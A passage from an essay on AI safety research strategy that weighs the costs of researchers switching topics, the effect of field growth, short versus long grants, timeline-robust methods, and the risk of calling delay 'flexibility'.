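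*The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) found a penalty for changing disciplines even among doctoral applicants, who have less expertise to lose than established researchers. People applying in a new discipline were less likely to get in, and those who enrolled were less likely to graduate and no more likely to do exceptional work. A recommendation from someone who had published in the new discipline seemed to remove about three quarters of the penalty at admission. This suggests that near-term and long-horizon researchers could make switching easier, with fairly little effort, by getting to know each other's work well enough to vouch for people who want to cross over.

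These studies probably overstate the difficulty of small changes of topic within AI safety. A researcher who moves from interpretability to AI control keeps most of their programming skills and colleagues, while one who moves from testing language models to mathematical theory is much more like the applicants who changed discipline.

The drawback of hiring generalists instead depends on how fast the field is moving. Teodoridis, Bikard and Vakili (2019), in *Creativity at the Knowledge Frontier*, studied mathematicians before and after the collapse of the Soviet Union. The collapse suddenly gave the rest of the world access to new results, much more in some areas of theoretical mathematics than in others, which let them compare specialists and generalists at different rates of change. Roberto (2018), in *Generalists vs. Specialists*, explains their hypothesis that generalists do best in slow-moving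 fields because they can bring in ideas from outside, while specialists do best in fast-moving ones. In an earlier version of the research, *Can specialization foster creativity*, Teodoridis, Vakili and Bikard (2017) explain that deep expertise helps specialists spot the opportunities that new results create.

AI is a fast-moving field, so this evidence favours specialists. But it comes from mathematicians who worked mostly on their own problems, and it measures creativity rather than the ability to switch when a forecast changes. Nobody seems to have measured how much output a safety team loses by hiring generalists. If the loss is 10%, the team example supports hiring generalists when forecasts are 70% reliable but not when they are 60% reliable.

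A growing field can change direction without anyone switching subject. If a field with 50 near-term and 50 long-horizon specialists grows by 25% a year and every newcomer joins the near-term side, that side's share rises from 50% to 60% after one year and 68% after two. With growth of 10% a year, it reaches only 59% after two years. Funders can bring about this shift through the training places and first jobs they pay for, and existing researchers keep their expertise.

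### Short grants

A funder that makes one-year grants can change its priorities every year. Some funders specialise in quick grants. According to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, Manifund can make grants within days, and BlueDot Impact makes quick grants to individuals and new projects. The two together expected to give about $10 million in 2026, about 1% of Coefficient Giving's expected total. Lightcone Commons, a new fund, plans four rounds a year, with about two months between the deadline and the recommendations in its first round.

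This flexibility benefits the funder but places some of the burden on researchers. If each application takes a month of work, one-year grants use up about 8% of a team's time and three-year grants about 3%. That difference roughly equals the entire benefit of flexibility when the forecast was 60% reliable. Short grants also make long projects harder to start. Few people will begin a six-year doctorate with one year of funding, and *We need unhobbled donors* argues that funders' inability to promise future money already makes founding an organisation riskier.

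Funders could also pay researchers to change direction. Myers (2019), in *Scientist led or mission oriented*, was surprised that almost no major science funder does this. Grants nearly always pay for results, and Myers knew of none meant simply to let a scientist change a laboratory's focus. A safety funder could offer long-horizon researchers a secure multi-year grant, plus six months' pay to retrain if the forecast changes, so that they could commit to slow work and still be able to switch.

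### Work that is useful whenever AI arrives

A team may not need to switch if its methods work on any timeline. Suppose it could build a monitoring method worth 8 whether AI arrives early or late. That is less than the best choice would yield in either case, but more than the 7 it can expect by committing to near-term work. The flexible team does better than 8 only if its forecast is right at least two thirds of the time, before counting any loss from waiting. Google DeepMind's stated preference for safety measures it can deploy at any time fits this reasoning.

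It is hard to know which methods will last. Tests and safeguards designed for one generation of AI systems can be outdated within a year or two, and a theory that applies to every possible system may not help with any of them in time. Cook and Corlouer guessed that only 1–30% of the research done on language models in 2022 would still be useful if AGI didn't arrive until 2050. A team that assumes its method is worth 8 whether AGI arrives early or late should check the late figure especially carefully. If that figure is really 4, the method is no better than ordinary near-term work when AGI arrives late, and it has to be worth more than 10 in the early case to make up for it.

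### When flexibility becomes an excuse

An organization can easily put off a hard decision and call the delay flexibility. *We need unhobbled donors* cites a report that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, holds several hundred million dollars but paid out only about $30 million in 2025. The institute may have good reasons, but an outsider can't tell from these figures whether it is saving for a particular opportunity or just spending slowly.

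Bernanke's rule suggests that a group could tell the difference in its own case by writing down what information it is waiting for, when it expects to have it, and what it would do after each possible result. If every result leads to the same choice, as with the 55% reliable forecast, the group should make that choice now. It should also set a date by which it will decide even if the information hasn't come. In the team example, a team with no forecast by that date should commit to near-term work. It risks little by being wrong about the averages, because the two kinds of work are only one point apart.
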